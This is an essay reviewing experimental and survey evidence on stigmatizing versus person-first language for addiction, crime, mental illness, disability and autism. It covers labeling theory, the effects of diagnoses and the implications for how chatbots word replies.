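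The surveys also included eight mock news stories. In six of them, labels lowered support for a reform or for the people in the story, though by less than one might expect from the word associations. Elderbroom and colleagues report an "8 point swing" on letting people with felony convictions vote, which adds the gain in support to the loss in opposition. Support itself was 51% with the label and 55% without it. With about 700 people in each group, a difference that large would appear about 13% of the time even if the wording had no effect. The effect was a little larger for a story about sealing criminal records, where positive reactions rose from 31% to 37%. The wording had no overall effect in two stories, one about cash bail for "defendants" and one about whether released "inmates" would be good for their communities.

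People aged 50 and over reacted most strongly. Among them, 79% chose a negative description for "felon" and 54% did for the longer phrase. They were also the least likely to believe that such words affected their views, so asking users whether a model's wording influences them would be a poor way to find out.

Academic experiments on convictions have found smaller effects or none. Schumann and Zohny cite one in which person-first wording slightly lowered readers' estimates of how likely people convicted of violence were to reoffend (d = 0.21), but did not change their estimates for people convicted of property or drug offenses. According to Tomlin and colleagues, 1,015 Americans held fewer negative stereotypes about a "person who was formerly incarcerated" than about an "ex-convict". In their own experiment, 668 people in Britain reacted better to a "person working towards recovery using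 forensic mental health services" than to a "mentally disordered offender". The phrase that got better reactions puts the person first, but it also describes them as trying to get better.

Robles, Cheema and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions*, found no effect even from very harsh words. Their participants read a mock newspaper notice about a man's release after a sexual offense. Different versions used person-first wording, "sex offender", a diagnostic label such as "pedophile", or the name of an offense, such as "rapist". Participants' opinions of him were equally negative in every version. Earlier experiments had conflicted. In one, "sex offender" increased support for registries and limits on where people may live, but another found no difference between "sex offenders" and "persons with sexual convictions".

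Robles and colleagues analyzed responses from only 297 of the 493 people they recruited, mainly because many rushed or misremembered the story. That left about 74 people per label, enough to detect a medium effect reliably but not a small one. Still, "child molester" is about as stigmatizing as a label gets. Once readers know that someone has been convicted of a sexual offense against a child, the label may add little stigma.

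### Word order alone

Mallinson, Giannakopoulou and Clements (2022), in *The Impact of Linguistic Form of Labels on Desire for Social Distance*, ran the cleanest test of grammar. They put the names of four conditions, schizophrenia, alcoholism, anorexia and agoraphobia (a fear of open or crowded places), into three forms, such as "a schizophrenic", "a schizophrenic person" and "a person with schizophrenia". Participants read a definition of the condition and then rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be, for example, to have lunch with such a person or trust them with a child.

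Using a phrase like "a person with alcoholism" instead of "an alcoholic" made no significant difference to readers' reactions for any condition, either among 294 people recruited mostly through a university or among 230 recruited through local social media groups across Britain. Knowing someone with the condition, or having had it, made a clearer difference. In the second sample, the average desire for distance from someone with schizophrenia was 1.97 among people with such experience and 2.54 among people without it. This experience was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause, but the gap was far larger than any difference between wordings.

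A result of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to find it. Mallinson and colleagues calculated how many people they would have needed for an 80% chance of detecting the tiny differences they saw in the first sample: 1,526 for anorexia, 2,158 for alcoholism and 3,967 for schizophrenia. These figures are unstable because the calculation assumes that the observed differences, which may be pure chance, are the true effects. The size of effect that the experiment could detect is more informative. With nearly 100 people per form, it had a good chance of detecting a d of about 0.4 or more between two forms, roughly the size of the difference in Ashford's pilot. The experiment is therefore evidence against a medium effect of grammar on social distance, but it cannot exclude a small one.

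Mallinson and colleagues report a fairly large effect size for agoraphobia, 0.39 on a different scale called f, where 0.25 is medium. This looks like a mistake, because their test found no significant difference and its printed result implies an effect size of about 0.11, similar to those for the other conditions.

They were partly responding to an experiment by Cuttler and Ryckman, which found that person-first wording did help. In that experiment, 303 people rated characters with five different disorders on ten unflattering traits, and 21 of the 50 comparisons were significant. Mallinson and colleagues object that anyone who makes 50 comparisons will find some differences by chance. The objection is fair, but chance alone would produce only two or three significant results on average. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so if one group happened to contain harsher judges, that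 could skew many comparisons at once.

Noun labels might also encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a fixed inner nature. "He's a schizophrenic" could suggest that the illness defines him and always will. In an experiment with 513 adults, *Effects of Language on Social Essentialist Beliefs and Stigma about Mental Illness* compared forms such as "an autistic", "an autistic person" and "a person with autism". Readers of person-first wording held weaker essentialist beliefs about real mental illnesses than readers of noun labels, and readers with weaker essentialist beliefs also tended to hold less stigmatizing ones. But person-first wording reduced stigma for only some conditions, including depression but not autism.

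The experiment also included invented illnesses, for which wording had no effect on essentialism. This is surprising because, if the grammar itself suggested a fixed nature, the effect should be easiest to see with an illness that readers know nothing about. One explanation is that a noun such as "schizophrenic" reminds readers of beliefs they already hold, and they have no such beliefs about an invented illness.

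Obesity has had less attention. *The Effect of Person-First Language on Obesity Stigma* (2024) tested whether person-first wording makes readers blame a person less for their weight, and whether this reduces stigma. The experiment had 299 young adults in the United States, some of whom read about a person without obesity. Compared with identity-first wording, person-first wording did not reduce prejudice, stereotypes or support for punitive policies by lowering blame. The analysis did not test whether the wording affects these in other ways.

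Some experiments have found that a change of grammar alters readers' attitudes. In one that Schumann and Zohny cite, people felt more sympathy and were more willing to help when they read about "people with addiction" instead of "addicts" (d = 0.61). In another, by Granello and Gibbs and cited by Tomlin and colleagues, 701 people had more tolerant attitudes toward "people with mental illnesses" than toward "the mentally ill", again with medium effects. The name of the condition hardly changed in either experiment. An older experiment by St. Louis tested twelve pairs of terms and found that person-first wording improved impressions for only two, "leper" and "psychotic". Both words are also used as insults, as "addict" is, so readers may react to the insult more than to the grammar.

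Tomlin and colleagues conclude that there is "a consistent link" between person-first language and less stigmatizing attitudes, although they call the data limited and recommend only cautious adoption. "Consistent" is too strong given the null results for mental illness, obesity and sexual offenses, which their editorial does not discuss.

Everyday evidence that people who say "schizophrenics" are more prejudiced also needs careful interpretation. Mallinson and colleagues point to research in which people with less empathy and more stigmatizing attitudes preferred noun labels. If prejudice leads people to choose the noun, changing the noun will not necessarily reduce the prejudice.

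### When person-first wording made things worse

Schumann and Zohny's experiment found that person-first wording can help one group and hurt another. It was a registered report, so the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterward. In the published plan, Schumann and Zohny (2024) predicted that person-first wording would help people with a physical disability more than people who had committed a violent crime. They reasoned that people care more about their views on crime and so would be slower to change them.

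They recruited 681 participants in Britain, as planned, but the results cover only 522. They excluded four people who failed an attention check, 95 who misremembered which term they had read, and 71 who had a physical disability or had committed a violent crime. Some people fell into more than one of these categories. Each participant rated one of five groups: "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime", "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability", or, for comparison, "most people".

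The ratings ran from 1 to 5. Positive stereotypes were "knowledgeable" and "open-minded", and negative ones were "arrogant" and "controlling". A high score is good only in the first row.

| Average rating | "violent criminals" | "people who have committed a violent crime" | "the physically disabled" | "people with a physical disability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stereotypes | 2.63 | 2.58 | 3.79 | 3.49 |
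| Negative stereotypes | 3.88 | 3.49 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Dehumanization | 3.50 | 3.40 | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| Fear, disgust and upset | 4.25 | 3.86 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Unwillingness to have contact | 4.50 | 4.08 | 1.71 | 1.79 |

For violent crime, person-first wording reduced negative stereotypes, negative feelings and unwillingness to have contact, each by roughly half a standard deviation. It did not significantly change positive stereotypes or dehumanization. The dehumanization result fits poorly with the usual explanation that person-first language works by reminding readers of the person's humanity.

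For disability, person-first wording lowered positive stereotypes by 0.30 points (d of about 0.4). It also raised dehumanization by 0.17 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if wording had no effect, was 0.029, and Schumann and Zohny had planned their sample around a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing five outcomes. "Dehumanization" also sounds worse than what they measured. Participants rated how calm, curious, inflexible and unsophisticated the group was, on the theory that people share these traits with animals, so someone who thought disabled people slightly less curious would score as dehumanizing them slightly more.

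The remaining three outcomes for disability showed no benefit. The researchers tested these only for improvement, so the results cannot rule out harm. Negative stereotypes rose slightly, from 1.65 to 1.85.

The positive result for crime has a weakness too. Of the 136 people who read "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 later remembered it as "violent criminals", and Schumann and Zohny excluded them. Nobody made the opposite mistake. The exclusions could have skewed the comparison, because people who remember the gentler phrase may be more sympathetic to begin with. But when Schumann and Zohny repeated the analysis with 673 people, including most of those they had excluded, they got largely the same pattern, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole effect.

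As with "habitual offender", the terms may also bring different people to mind. "Violent criminals" suggests people who are habitually violent, while "people who have committed a violent crime" includes someone who once threw a punch outside a pub. Both groups of participants read the same definition, which ranged from common assault to murder, but the phrases may still have suggested different typical cases.

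Participants already rated disabled people above "most people", which left little room for improvement. That could explain why "people with a physical disability" did not raise ratings, but not why it lowered them. Schumann and Zohny suggest that "the physically disabled" may have struck some readers as disrespectful and made them defend the group by rating it more highly. They also suggest that person-first wording works better for things that people can change. Someone can stop committing crimes, but wording that separates a person from a permanent disability may not make the disability seem any less permanent.

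In principle, person-first language applies to everyone, so a writer who mentions "children with autism" should also mention "children with typical development". In *The use of person-first language in scholarly writing may accentuate stigma*, the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher (2017) found that scholars don't write this way. They used person-first wording more for children with disabilities than for children without them, more for disabled children than for disabled adults, and most for children with the most stigmatized disabilities. A reader who has absorbed this pattern could take "person with" as a sign that something shameful will follow. The National Federation of the Blind made much the same complaint in 1993.

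Gernsbacher counted how writers use person-first wording and did not test how readers respond to it. Schumann and Zohny's disability result fits her idea, but it also fits their other explanations. If person-first wording does signal stigma, the signal was not strong enough to prevent the effect for violent crime. An experiment could test her idea by having participants first read a text that uses person-first wording either for everyone or only for stigmatized groups, and then measuring their reaction to "people with a physical disability".

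Gernsbacher's argument also applies to chatbots. In Hackl's test, ChatGPT replaced "schizophrenic patients" but not "cancer patients", the same uneven pattern that she found among scholars. A developer concerned about this could use the same grammar for cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia, whether or not it is person-first. A rule that requires person-first wording only for stigmatized conditions would reproduce the pattern.

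### Reading answers written by a model

All of these experiments used text that people had written for the purpose. In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead randomly assigned people to read a language model's answers to Reddit questions about opioid use disorder, Reddit users' answers to the same questions, or nothing. In one experiment, 2,141 people took part once. In another, 107 people took part every day for 14 days, with new material each day.

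Both before and after, participants reported their attitudes toward medication for opioid addiction, people with the disorder, and the disorder itself, including whether full recovery is possible. The attitude scale runs from 1 to 5, and a positive number in the table means attitudes became less stigmatizing.

| Average change in attitude | Model's answers | Reddit users' answers | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
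| Medication, read once | +0.248 | +0.008 | +0.113 |
| People with the disorder, read once | +0.058 | −0.112 | +0.022 |
| The disorder itself, read once | −0.229 | −0.437 | −0.164 |
| Medication, 14 days | +0.435 | +0.048 | +0.092 |
| People with the disorder, 14 days | −0.247 | −0.303 | −0.419 |
| The disorder itself, 14 days | +0.193 | +0.058 | −0.022 |

The model's answers clearly improved attitudes toward medication, which many people dismiss as replacing one drug with another. They did not significantly improve attitudes toward people with the disorder, compared with reading nothing. After a single reading, attitudes toward the disorder itself were slightly worse than after reading nothing, a statistically significant difference. Two weeks of reading appeared to reverse this, but the sample was much smaller and the difference from reading nothing fell just short of significance. This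 work therefore supports the claim that chatbots reduce stigma mainly for attitudes toward a treatment.

Reading Reddit users' answers once was worse than reading nothing on all three measures. The model's answers therefore look much better when compared with Reddit answers than with reading nothing. Which comparison a developer should use depends on what the user would otherwise have read.

Mittal and colleagues also report that people who began with the most stigmatizing attitudes became less stigmatizing after reading the model's answers, while those who began with the most approving attitudes became less approving. People with extreme scores on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the middle on the next, whatever they read in between, so this result does not necessarily mean that the answers harmed sympathetic readers. The same pattern appeared among people who read the Reddit answers.

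None of this evidence isolates the effect of vocabulary. The model's answers contained more optimistic and supportive language than the Reddit answers, and readers found them more credible and informative. The two sets of answers may also have given different advice. Any of these differences could have changed attitudes toward medication, even if both sets had used the word "addict" equally often. To measure the effect of a model's terms, researchers would have to compare two versions of one answer to a question like the sister's, identical except that one says "alcoholic" and the other says "person with alcohol use disorder".

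## What a diagnostic name does to the person who receives it

Most of those experiments compared one name with another, but a model can also leave the diagnostic name out. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that for the past month he has slept badly, lost interest in his work and snapped at his wife. The model could reply that these are common symptoms of depression or that he sounds worn out and unhappy, and in either case advise him to see a doctor. The name might lead him to treatment sooner, but it might also convince him that he has a lasting illness he can do little about, or make him afraid of what his employer would think.

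Labeling theory is the best-known attempt to explain how a name could cause this kind of harm. It began as an explanation of crime and drug use, and its early versions made much stronger claims than the version most researchers use today.

### Labeling theory and its critics

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that an act becomes deviant only when people make a rule against it and apply the rule to someone. Their reaction can produce more of the behavior they object to. One of Becker's examples was drug addiction. Because the law bans the drug, an addict has to buy it illegally at a high price, and he may steal to pay for it. The public takes the theft as proof of what addicts are like, although the ban helped cause it.

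Thomas Scheff extended the idea to mental illness in *Being Mentally Ill* (1966). Many people sometimes behave strangely, for instance by talking to themselves, and usually others ignore it and it passes. Occasionally, in a crisis, relatives or officials call it mental illness. Everyone has known since childhood how a "crazy" person is supposed to act, so the labeled person already knows the role. Doctors reward patients who accept the role by praising their "insight", and employers and neighbors make it hard to leave. In this way, an episode that might have passed becomes a lifelong condition. Scheff considered labeling the most important single cause of such lifelong conditions.

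From 1970 onward, the sociologist Walter Gove objected that this gets the order wrong. He argued that most people who enter a psychiatric hospital already have serious symptoms, and that their families have often put off calling it mental illness for as long as possible. In his view, neighbors reject patients because of how they behave, and the label also brings treatment, which makes the behavior less troubling. If Gove is right, the man's wife will react to his temper whether or not it has a name, and the name may help him get treatment that improves it.

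Some experiments that varied both the behavior and the label seemed to support Gove, because on average the label made little difference. In 1987, Link, Cullen and colleagues showed that two opposite reactions had canceled each other out. Learning that someone had been in a mental hospital made people want more distance from him if they thought mental patients were dangerous, and less if they did not. The effect of a diagnostic name therefore depends on beliefs that a chatbot usually has no information about. Opposite reactions could also have canceled out in some studies that found no effect of wording.

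Bruce Link and colleagues then developed a modified labeling theory, which does not hold that labels create mental illness. Link, Struening and colleagues (2001), in *Stigma as a Barrier to Recovery*, set out its steps:

1. People learn early in life, from family, friends and the media, how others regard mental patients. They come to expect that most people will think a patient less trustworthy and less intelligent, and will not want to hire, befriend or marry one.
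2. These beliefs have little personal importance until someone develops a serious mental illness and enters treatment. They then apply to that person.
3. Fearing rejection, the person becomes guarded or defensive, or avoids people altogether. Some also keep the illness secret.
4. These precautions can cost the person friends, work and income, and the person may conclude that he or she is worth less than others.

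Expecting other people to believe the stereotype is enough for this to happen, even if nobody rejects the person. Unlike self-stigma, this process doesn't require the person to agree with the stereotype.

In Becker's and Scheff's accounts, the harm comes from employers, relatives and officials who know about the label, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer. The process Link describes can begin in private, because the man already has beliefs about what people think of depression. However, Link's theory mainly concerns people whom a psychiatrist has diagnosed and treated, often in a hospital. A sentence in a chat is a much smaller event, and the theory leaves open whether it could have the same effect.

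### Expecting rejection

Between 1995 and 1997, Link, Struening and colleagues tested the later steps at a clubhouse, a program where people with mental illness spend time together as members. The analysis covers 70 members who answered questions at the start and six months later. Of these, 55 also answered after two years. Just over half had schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, and the median member had been in hospital five times.

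Most members expected rejection. About three-quarters thought employers would discriminate against former psychiatric patients, and 63% said they would avoid anyone who thought less of them for having had treatment. Members also had lower self-esteem than the general population. Thirty-seven percent of them were inclined to feel that they were failures, compared with 10% of Americans in a national survey.

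The researchers then looked at whether expecting rejection at the start predicted low self-esteem later, after adjusting for the member's original self-esteem, sex and diagnosis. They estimated that a member at the 90th percentile for expected rejection was 8.8 times as likely to have low self-esteem as one at the 10th percentile. For the tendency to avoid people, the figure was 7. Both figures come from logistic regression, which compares odds, so "8.8 times as likely" probably overstates the difference. If 10% of the members with low expectations of rejection had low self-esteem, 8.8 times the odds would mean that 49% of those with high expectations did, which is about five times as many and still a strong association.

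People with low self-esteem may also be quicker to expect rejection. The clubhouse study found some sign of this at six months, but not at two years. Van Zelst, van Nierop and colleagues (2014), in *Stereotype Awareness, Self-Esteem and Psychopathology in People with Psychosis*, found the same association among 186 patients in the Netherlands and Belgium. They measured everything at one point in time and suggested that high self-esteem may protect people from dwelling on stereotypes. The clubhouse study is better evidence that expecting rejection comes first, because it followed people over time, but each probably affects the other.

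Neither study isolates the effect of a diagnostic name. Every clubhouse member was already a psychiatric patient, so there was no comparison group with the same symptoms and no label. The researchers gave about half of the members a program designed to help them cope with stigma, and it had no measurable effect on their expectations of rejection or their self-esteem. Gentler wording from a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to undo the effects of stigma.

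People can fear the consequences of a diagnosis without knowing much about its stereotype. For *A qualitative exploration of the experience of individual-level stigma among adolescents*, Thomas and Lipps (2025) interviewed 67 Jamaicans aged 12 to 19 who had conditions such as HIV, sickle cell disease, epilepsy, diabetes and depression. The adolescents knew few of the stereotypes about their own illness, but hid it because they expected others to treat them badly. Using an unfamiliar clinical term may therefore not protect people from this fear.

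### Adding a diagnosis to a description

To isolate the effect of a name, researchers give people the same description with and without it. According to *Beyond case vignettes*, such experiments have had mixed results for mental illness. The evidence is better for schoolchildren because a review by Franz and colleagues combined 284 effects from 60 experiments in which teachers and other adults judged a child with or without a label such as "learning disability". On average, the label made judgments less favorable, with an effect of g = −0.42 (Hedges' g is almost the same measure as Cohen's d).

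The harm was clearest for academic judgments, such as how well the child would do at school. The labels did not significantly change adults' other evaluations of the child or what they thought had caused the problem. Labels did more harm when adults knew nothing else about the child than when they also read a description, although a few very large results accounted for much of this difference. Franz and colleagues advise professionals to give parents and teachers a label only with a thorough explanation, which seems sensible for a chatbot too.

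The average effect of −0.42 may be larger than the effect of labels in use today. Some of the experiments tested terms that schools have since abandoned, such as "educable mentally retarded". Newer experiments also found smaller effects, perhaps because attitudes have improved or because journals used to publish mainly striking results. The typical experiment had 77 participants, which gave it less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of average size.

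Most vignette experiments on mental illness describe someone who is clearly ill. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) examines harder cases, in which it is unclear whether the person is ill. The researchers started with descriptions of people whose symptoms ranged from mild to severe. One group of participants rated how far they agreed that each person had a mental disorder, and the researchers chose the descriptions rated closest to the middle of the scale. Other participants then read these descriptions, and half of them also saw a sentence stating that the person had a diagnosis.

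In the first experiment, 261 American adults each read about depression, bipolar disorder and generalized anxiety disorder. In the second, 684 each read about one condition, either post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or binge eating disorder. The ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | First experiment, with and without diagnosis | Second experiment, with and without diagnosis |
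|---|---|---|
| Suitable for professional treatment | 4.13 and 3.81 | 4.05 and 3.91 |
| Reader's empathy | 3.43 and 3.15 | 3.30 and 3.26 (not significant) |
| Deserves allowances at work, school or home | 3.44 and 3.30 (not significant) | 2.56 and 2.44 |
| Problems will last | 3.11 and 2.74 | 2.78 and 2.71 (not significant) |
| Has control over the problems | not measured separately | 3.01 and 3.17 |

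Only the effect on treatment appeared in both experiments. Readers also gave the labeled person more sympathy or leeway, but thought that person would stay ill longer or had less control. The significant effects in the second experiment were all small (d of about 0.17 to 0.27). A diagnosis did not make readers see the problems as central to the person's identity, which eases one common worry somewhat.

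The effects also depended on the condition. In the first experiment, the label had clear effects for bipolar disorder, hardly any for depression and none for anxiety. In the second, the effects on treatment and control were strongest for binge eating. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis changes readers' minds most when they would not otherwise have thought of the behavior as an illness. Readers may see binge eating as a lack of self-control until they learn it has a clinical name. A model that names a condition the user has never considered is therefore likely to have more influence than one that describes a low mood as depression.

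### The word and the doctor

Saying that someone "has been diagnosed with" a disorder names the disorder and tells readers that a professional thinks the person is ill. A chatbot can supply the name, but not the professional's opinion. Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska (2025), in *Label matters*, tried to separate the name from the opinion. In their first experiment, 684 American adults read about Alex, who sleeps badly, can't concentrate and has lost interest in her job and her books. The story had four endings: Alex wondered what was going on, wondered whether she might have depression, learned from a doctor that she had a "medical condition", or learned from a doctor that she had depression.

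Readers then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Alex had depression. They were more confident if a doctor had diagnosed depression (an average of 83) than if a doctor had diagnosed a medical condition (77). They were not more confident if Alex had only wondered about depression (74) than if she had wondered what was going on (78), a difference small enough to be chance. Most readers recognized the symptoms without the word "depression", so it had little effect on their ratings.

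Kulwicka and colleagues report a more surprising result from asking readers whether Alex had "some medical condition". The average rating was 77 when the doctor mentioned a medical condition, but only 68 when the doctor diagnosed depression, about the same as when there was no doctor in the story. They conclude that the word "depression" makes a diagnosis seem less legitimate. A simpler explanation is possible. In the version without the label, the doctor told Alex that she had a medical condition, so readers who were asked whether she had one only had to repeat the doctor's statement.

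Two larger experiments produced broadly the same pattern, whether or not readers had experienced depression. In the third experiment, the pattern appeared for a man called John but not for a woman called Margaret. These results don't resolve the problem with the wording. A fairer version would have the doctor diagnose a specific physical illness, such as an underactive thyroid, or say only that Alex needs treatment.

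These experiments measure what other people think of a person with a diagnosis, and the man himself may react differently. Altmann and colleagues cite a study by Ahuvia and colleagues in which college students who called themselves depressed felt less able to control their symptoms than other students whose symptoms were equally severe. Readers in the experiments also gave people with a diagnosis lower ratings of control. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to call themselves depressed, and students who already felt helpless may have been more likely to adopt the word.

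### Less blame and less hope

The mixed-blessings model, proposed by the psychologists Nick Haslam and Erlend Kvaale, describes the effects of explaining mental illness by genes or the brain. A medical name can suggest the same explanation. People tend to blame someone for a problem they think the person could have prevented, so they will blame a man less for his drinking if they attribute it to a brain disease. But they may also infer that he can't do much to recover. A biological cause can also encourage essentialism and make him seem unpredictable or dangerous.

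The benefit and the harm both come from the belief that the person is not in control. It may be possible to have the benefit without the harm, though, because people can recover from some illnesses they couldn't have prevented. Lebowitz and Ahn found that people were less pessimistic about depression after learning that its biology can change.

John Kelly, who had earlier compared "substance abuser" with "substance use disorder", went on to test several medical terms for addiction. In *A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma*, Kelly, Greene and Abry (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of 3,635 American adults a vignette about Alex, a man or a woman in treatment for opioid use. The staff were teaching Alex how to understand this drug use, and each reader saw a version in which they called it by one of the six terms in the table below. Readers answered on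 a scale from 1 to 6.

| Term | "Blame" | Expects recovery | Needs continuing care | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chronically relapsing brain disease | 4.13 | 3.70 | 4.79 | 2.75 |
| brain disease | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.62 | 2.74 |
| disease | 4.44 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 2.71 |
| illness | 4.38 | 3.75 | 4.68 | 2.73 |
| disorder | 4.37 | 3.75 | 4.60 | 2.69 |
| problem | 4.49 | 3.87 | 4.53 | 2.62 |

At first sight, these results are what the mixed-blessings model predicts. "Chronically relapsing brain disease" produced the lowest blame score, but readers who saw it were less hopeful about Alex, and considered Alex slightly more dangerous, than readers who saw "opioid problem". Kelly and colleagues conclude that no single term is best for every purpose, and recommend the brain disease term for reducing blame and "opioid problem" for encouraging hope.

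The result for blame is weaker than it looks, because none of the three statements on the blame scale was about blame. The statements were that Alex's addiction was genetic, that it was very likely inherited, and that it was entirely due to a chemical imbalance in the brain. Readers evidently got a high "blame" score by disagreeing. The experiment shows that people who read "brain disease" are more likely to believe in a biological cause, which is close to what the words mean. The researchers had asked whether Alex was personally to blame, but they dropped that statement because it did not fit well with the others. They counted another, that Alex's condition was Alex's own fault, toward the danger score. Other research on mental illness links biological explanations with less blame, but this experiment does not show that calling addiction a "brain disease" reduces blame.

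The result for hope is more straightforward but small, since the gap between 3.70 and 3.87 is a d of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. It also doesn't seem to depend on the words "chronically relapsing", because readers were almost as pessimistic about a "disease", an "illness" or a "disorder". That matters for a chatbot because the usual clinical term is "opioid use disorder". However, Kelly and colleagues did not test "disorder" directly against "problem", and the difference of 0.12 is close to what chance could produce. They also did not preregister their analysis, and they describe the findings as exploratory.

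A more pessimistic reader may be just as well informed. Many people who stop using opioids relapse, and relapse is dangerous once their tolerance has fallen. A family that expects Alex to need continuing care may give better support than one that assumes the problem is over after a month. Hope helps most when it is accurate, so a model could reasonably add that many people recover and that staying in treatment improves the odds.

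Public summaries have made the evidence against the brain disease term sound stronger than it is. *Describing addiction as a "chronically relapsing brain disease"*, a summary from Kelly's own Recovery Research Institute, says that the term increased perceptions that the person should be socially excluded, but the terms made no significant difference to how much social distance readers wanted from Alex. Readers wanted 0.16 points more distance when Alex was a man than when Alex was a woman, which is a larger gap than between any two of the terms.

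### What a diagnosis is worth

People often welcome a diagnosis, for reasons these experiments barely measure. It can explain years of difficulty that a person had blamed on laziness or bad character. Franz and colleagues mention research in which a label helped parents understand their child's problems. A person may also need a diagnosis to get medication, insurance coverage or extra time in an exam. *Beyond case vignettes* describes a review by Sims and colleagues of interview studies with people who had received a diagnosis, and its results were also mixed.

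A diagnosis can also give people a community. In the clubhouse study, 67% of members found it easier to be friendly with people who had been psychiatric patients. The researchers counted this as a sign of withdrawal, since these members might be avoiding everyone else. But a group that understands their illness is one of the main things people hope to gain from a diagnosis, and the researchers could not tell from the questionnaire which members had given up on other people and which had found friends.

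Gove and Link may both have been right about part of the effect. In *Labeling mental illness*, Rosenfield (1997) found that among people with mental illness, the services that came with the label were associated with greater satisfaction with life, and stigma with less. A diagnostic name from a chatbot can make the user fear stigma at once, but any benefit from treatment depends on whether he goes on to see a doctor.

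That exchange is worthwhile for the woman's brother. Someone who drinks most of a bottle of vodka a day is a clear case. He may need medical help to stop safely, and a name like "alcohol use disorder" can help his sister find it. The case for naming is weaker when the symptoms are mild. People with mild problems are more likely to get better without treatment, so they have less to gain from a diagnosis, and believing they have no control could discourage them from trying. Treatment services also have limited room.

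Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of ideas such as trauma and mental disorder to cover milder experiences. Altmann and colleagues cite research by Tse and Haslam which found that people with broader ideas of mental disorder are more likely to diagnose themselves than equally distressed people with narrower ones. A chatbot that offered a diagnosis whenever someone described a bad month would encourage such self-diagnosis, but one that never named a condition would fail people who have been ill for years without knowing that treatment exists.

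A model also has less information than a doctor. It can ask the man how long he has felt this way, how much he drinks and what medicines he takes, but it can't examine him or order a blood test to rule out other causes. An underactive thyroid, for example, can also leave a person tired and low. The model therefore doesn't know enough to tell him "You have depression." It can say "These symptoms are common in depression, and a doctor can check for other causes," which gives him a term to look up without telling him that he has the illness.

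Many users will ask a model whether they have a particular condition, such as ADHD or bipolar disorder. Because models tend to mirror their users, the model may repeat the name as though it were an established diagnosis, and the user may take this for a second opinion. How much this matters depends on whether people treat a chatbot's agreement more like a doctor's diagnosis or their own hunch. Kulwicka's experiment could measure this with one more ending, in which Alex describes her symptoms to a chatbot and it replies that she may have depression.

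## What the people described want to be called

A diagnosis names a condition, but it doesn't settle what others should call the person who has it. Surveys can help, though different groups sometimes report opposite preferences. Among autistic adults, 87% in the United States preferred identity-first wording such as "autistic person", while 68% in the Netherlands preferred person-first wording such as "person with autism". A developer who relied on only one of these figures would pick the wrong default for most autistic users in the other country.

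### What autistic adults choose

The American figure comes from *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample*, by Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman. They surveyed 728 people, including 299 autistic adults, who had to choose between the two forms. About 39 of the autistic adults (13%) chose person-first wording.

For *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022) asked 654 autistic adults to mark every term they would be happy to use. Nearly 90% of them lived in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand or the United States.

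The Dutch figure comes from Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, in which 1,026 autistic adults picked one term from a short list. In a smaller Dutch survey, Bosman and Thijs (2023), *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community*, 215 adults rated how they would feel if told "you are autistic" or "you have autism", from 1 (really undesirable) to 7 (really desirable).

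| Survey | Autistic adults | Identity-first | Person-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboas and colleagues | 299, United States | 87% | 13% |
| Keating and colleagues | 654, English speakers worldwide | 79.5% happy to use "autistic person" | 23.9% happy to use "person with autism" |
| Buijsman and colleagues | 1,026, Netherlands | 22.7% | 68.3% |
| Bosman and Thijs | 215, Netherlands | average rating 4.00 | average rating 4.49 |

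The answer options in a survey affect these numbers a good deal. Bosman and Thijs report that in a British survey by Kenny and colleagues, where people could select several terms, 61% selected "autistic", 28% "person with autism" and 45% "on the autism spectrum". For the same survey, Buijsman and colleagues give about 40% for "autistic" and 18% for "person with autism", probably from a question that allowed only one answer. A forced choice between two forms, as in the American survey, would not have shown how many people were content with "on the autism spectrum".

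Broad categories can also combine different preferences. The Dutch person-first total includes 8.3% who chose "someone with Asperger's, PDD-NOS or McDD", and they may have wanted a more specific diagnosis rather than a particular word order. The identity-first total includes 16.9% who chose the noun *autisten* ("autistics"), almost three times the 5.8% who chose "autistic people", although style guides usually rank the noun as the worst form.

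In *‘I Am a Person Before My Label’*, 79.9% of participants liked "dyslexic", 56.7% liked "dyslexic person" and 36.4% liked "person with dyslexia". The first two terms are both identity-first, yet many more participants liked one than the other, so "identity-first" is too broad a category for a survey or a rule based on one. The result doesn't show that people would like to be called "a dyslexic", because "dyslexic" can also be an adjective, as in "I'm dyslexic".

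### Why the Dutch answered differently

Recruitment is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Keating and colleagues found participants through a research database, charities and social media. *Exploring an e-learning community’s response to the language and terminology use* points out that openly advertised studies of terminology may attract people who already know the debate and want to express an opinion. The 1,026 Dutch adults belonged to a national autism register, many of them for years, and answered the question in its yearly questionnaire.

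The register also had biases. Until 2020 its website used person-first language almost exclusively, which may have put off people who disliked it. The question was also leading: "Which label do you prefer when it comes to people with autism?"

Age can explain only a small part of the gap of more than 60 points between the American and Dutch surveys. Keating's participants were 32 on average, and the Dutch adults were 45. But among the Dutch adults, 29.5% of those aged 16 to 30 preferred identity-first wording, compared with 21.3% of those over 30, a difference of about eight points.

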